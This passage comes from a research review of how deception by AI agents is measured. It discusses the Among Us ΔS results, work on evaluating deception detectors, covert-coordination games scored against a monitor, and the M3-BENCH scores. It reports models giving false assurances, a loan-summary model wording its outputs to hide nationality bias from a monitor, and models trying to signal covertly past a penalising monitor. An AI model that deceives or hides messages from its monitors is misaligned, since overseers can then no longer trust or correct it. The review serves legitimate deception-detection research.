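If the crewmates' average suspicion of an impostor rises from 0.30 to 0.38, ΔS is −0.08. When 21 models played against copies of themselves, every model's average ΔS was negative, ranging from −0.167 to −0.005.

Mirakhor also ran 6,798 games between different models and rated each model by its win rate in each role. Models' crewmate ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with how accurately they identified impostors, but their impostor ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy. That correlation was no higher under two other rating systems. The number of impostors mattered far more. In games between copies of the same model with four crewmates, adding a second impostor and lengthening the game raised the impostors' win rate from 6.5% to 54.4%, while average ΔS changed only from −0.090 to −0.059.

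Mirakhor concludes that impostors won by killing and surviving, not by changing beliefs. The link between killing and winning is partly built into the measures. The strongest correlate of an impostor's rating, at 0.47, was a score that combines survival with the share of crewmates killed, and killing crewmates is the main way impostors win. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.60.

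A negative ΔS doesn't show that the lies failed either. Crewmates share evidence during a discussion, so suspicion of a guilty player should rise. If suspicion starts at 0.3 and would reach 0.6 with the impostor silent, an alibi that holds it to 0.4 has worked, even though ΔS is −0.1. A fairer test would replay the discussion with the impostor silent. The game program also gave impostors ready-made alibis and rejected statements that incriminated them, so the results don't show how well the models lie unaided.

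### Whether the agent meant to deceive

All these tests measure how an agent's behaviour affects its opponent, whether or not the agent intends that effect. Two particle agents that split between landmarks by habit hide the target just as well as two that planned to. For language models, researchers often want to establish intent too, which is much harder.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider methods for detecting when a model is strategically deceptive, meaning it systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue researchers lack such examples, for three reasons.

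Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playing in the garden before. But a poker player who bluffs is acting on a belief about what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to summarise loan applications. Its training rewards it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This fools the monitor, but it could be either a plan or a learned habit of wording.

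A model may also be playing a role. In one test scenario, the model is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written scenarios of this kind, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had.

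Finally, a prompt may change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it usually kept that identity even after being told to stop role-playing, though it easily dropped obviously fictional characters. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, in which case its false answers were honest mistakes.

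### Using a game to test a detector

Smith and colleagues propose a way to test a lie detector without labelling individual statements. Two equally skilled players compete in a game where lying well helps a player win. If neither has a lie detector, or both do, each should win half the time. If only one has it and it works, that player should win more often. This is the reverse of hiding the team's movements, because it gives one side extra information and measures how much the results change. The test needs many games, since a rise in win rate from 50% to 55% over 400 games is only two standard errors.

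The game should be one in which winning depends on lying well. Mirakhor found only a weak correlation between impostors' ratings and deceptive efficacy, which is a reason to check this before using Among Us. In Werewolf, the werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector could help simply by recognising werewolves rather than lies. Smith and colleagues raise this problem and suggest also testing the detector on related games. They also found that current models may struggle to lie without writing out their reasoning in private. A detector that reads a model's internal workings must therefore outperform simply reading that reasoning.

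### Setting definitions before play

If researchers define deception after reading the games, they can choose a definition that suits the results. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that sets the definitions first. Given a description of a behaviour, the system writes a working definition and scoring criteria, then selects or creates games in which the behaviour might be useful. It separately scores whether a model attempted the behaviour, whether the model carried it out, and whether the behaviour had the intended effect.

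Covert coordination means working with another agent through signals hidden from everyone else. In an example game, a sender knows whether a hidden state is 0 or 1 but may send only "Received." or "Received!". A scripted receiver treats the exclamation mark as a 1. Both players earn a point when the receiver is right, but a monitor deducts two points from the sender for messages that depend on the state.

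Gu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models attempted deception in 54.8% of the scored episodes but covert coordination in only 13.3% (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 22.5%). In 11 of the 19 covert-coordination scenarios with usable scores, no model attempted it. If the system had scored only success, it would not have distinguished a model that never tried to hide a signal from one that tried and failed.

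Gu and colleagues also compared altered games with matched control games where available. The alterations raised attempt rates by 10.9% on average across the six behaviours they studied. The average attempt rate was 45.2%, so many of the attempts would probably have happened without the alterations.

The scoring is biased towards finding the behaviour. A language model judges the game, and a programmed check overrides its verdict only when the check finds the behaviour. This corrects cases the judge missed but leaves its false alarms in the total.

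### Scoring the reasoning as well as the outcome

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) separately score a model's actions, the reasons it writes down and the messages it sends. They argue that results alone can misrepresent intent, since an agent may cooperate for several rounds to build trust and then exploit it. Their benchmark has 24 games that mix cooperation and competition. The table shows average scores out of 100 in the hardest group, which includes games with hidden roles and private information.

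| Model | Actions | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

The last two models wrote good reasoning but communicated poorly, which their actions alone would not have revealed. When an opponent can observe a team, scoring the written reasoning could distinguish a player that never thought about the opponent from one that did but chose its words badly. However, Xie and colleagues scored the reasoning with Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the models they tested. Good written reasoning also doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the result, because, as Smith and colleagues point out, it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

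### What a belief probe can get wrong

A similar objection applies to belief measurements, because a probe may not find what the agent represents. Some probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity. If such a probe can recover the target's position from an adversary's activity in Physical Deception, the adversary's network may store that position, or it may store only the agents' positions, from which the probe calculates the target's.

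A probe can also miss something that affects behaviour. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. The program may find each move by searching ahead, without an internal representation of "discovered attack". Similarly, a model could deceive regularly without any single internal signal for deception.

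A model playing an impostor may report beliefs that fit its cover story, so ΔS uses only the crewmates' reports. Mirakhor checked whether the probabilities crewmates gave matched how often the players they named were impostors. In games between different models, the average mismatch was at most 0.018. But always giving the same probability would have produced a mismatch of only about 0.022, so we can learn little from this check about whether the beliefs followed the evidence.

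Mirakhor also estimated beliefs from how strongly a model favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether a player was the impostor. When models played copies of themselves, the mismatch for these estimates rose to between 0.22 and 0.42, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for stated probabilities. Mirakhor attributes the increase to a shortage of data, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The check sorts predictions into 15 groups, and with only 100 predictions in a group, the typical sampling error would be at most 0.05.

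Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making the adversary act on its belief. In Physical Deception, they could stop an episode at a random moment and require the adversary to guess which landmark is the target, with a reward for being right. Its accuracy at each moment would show how early the team gave the target away, even if the adversary moved too slowly for its path to show what it knew.
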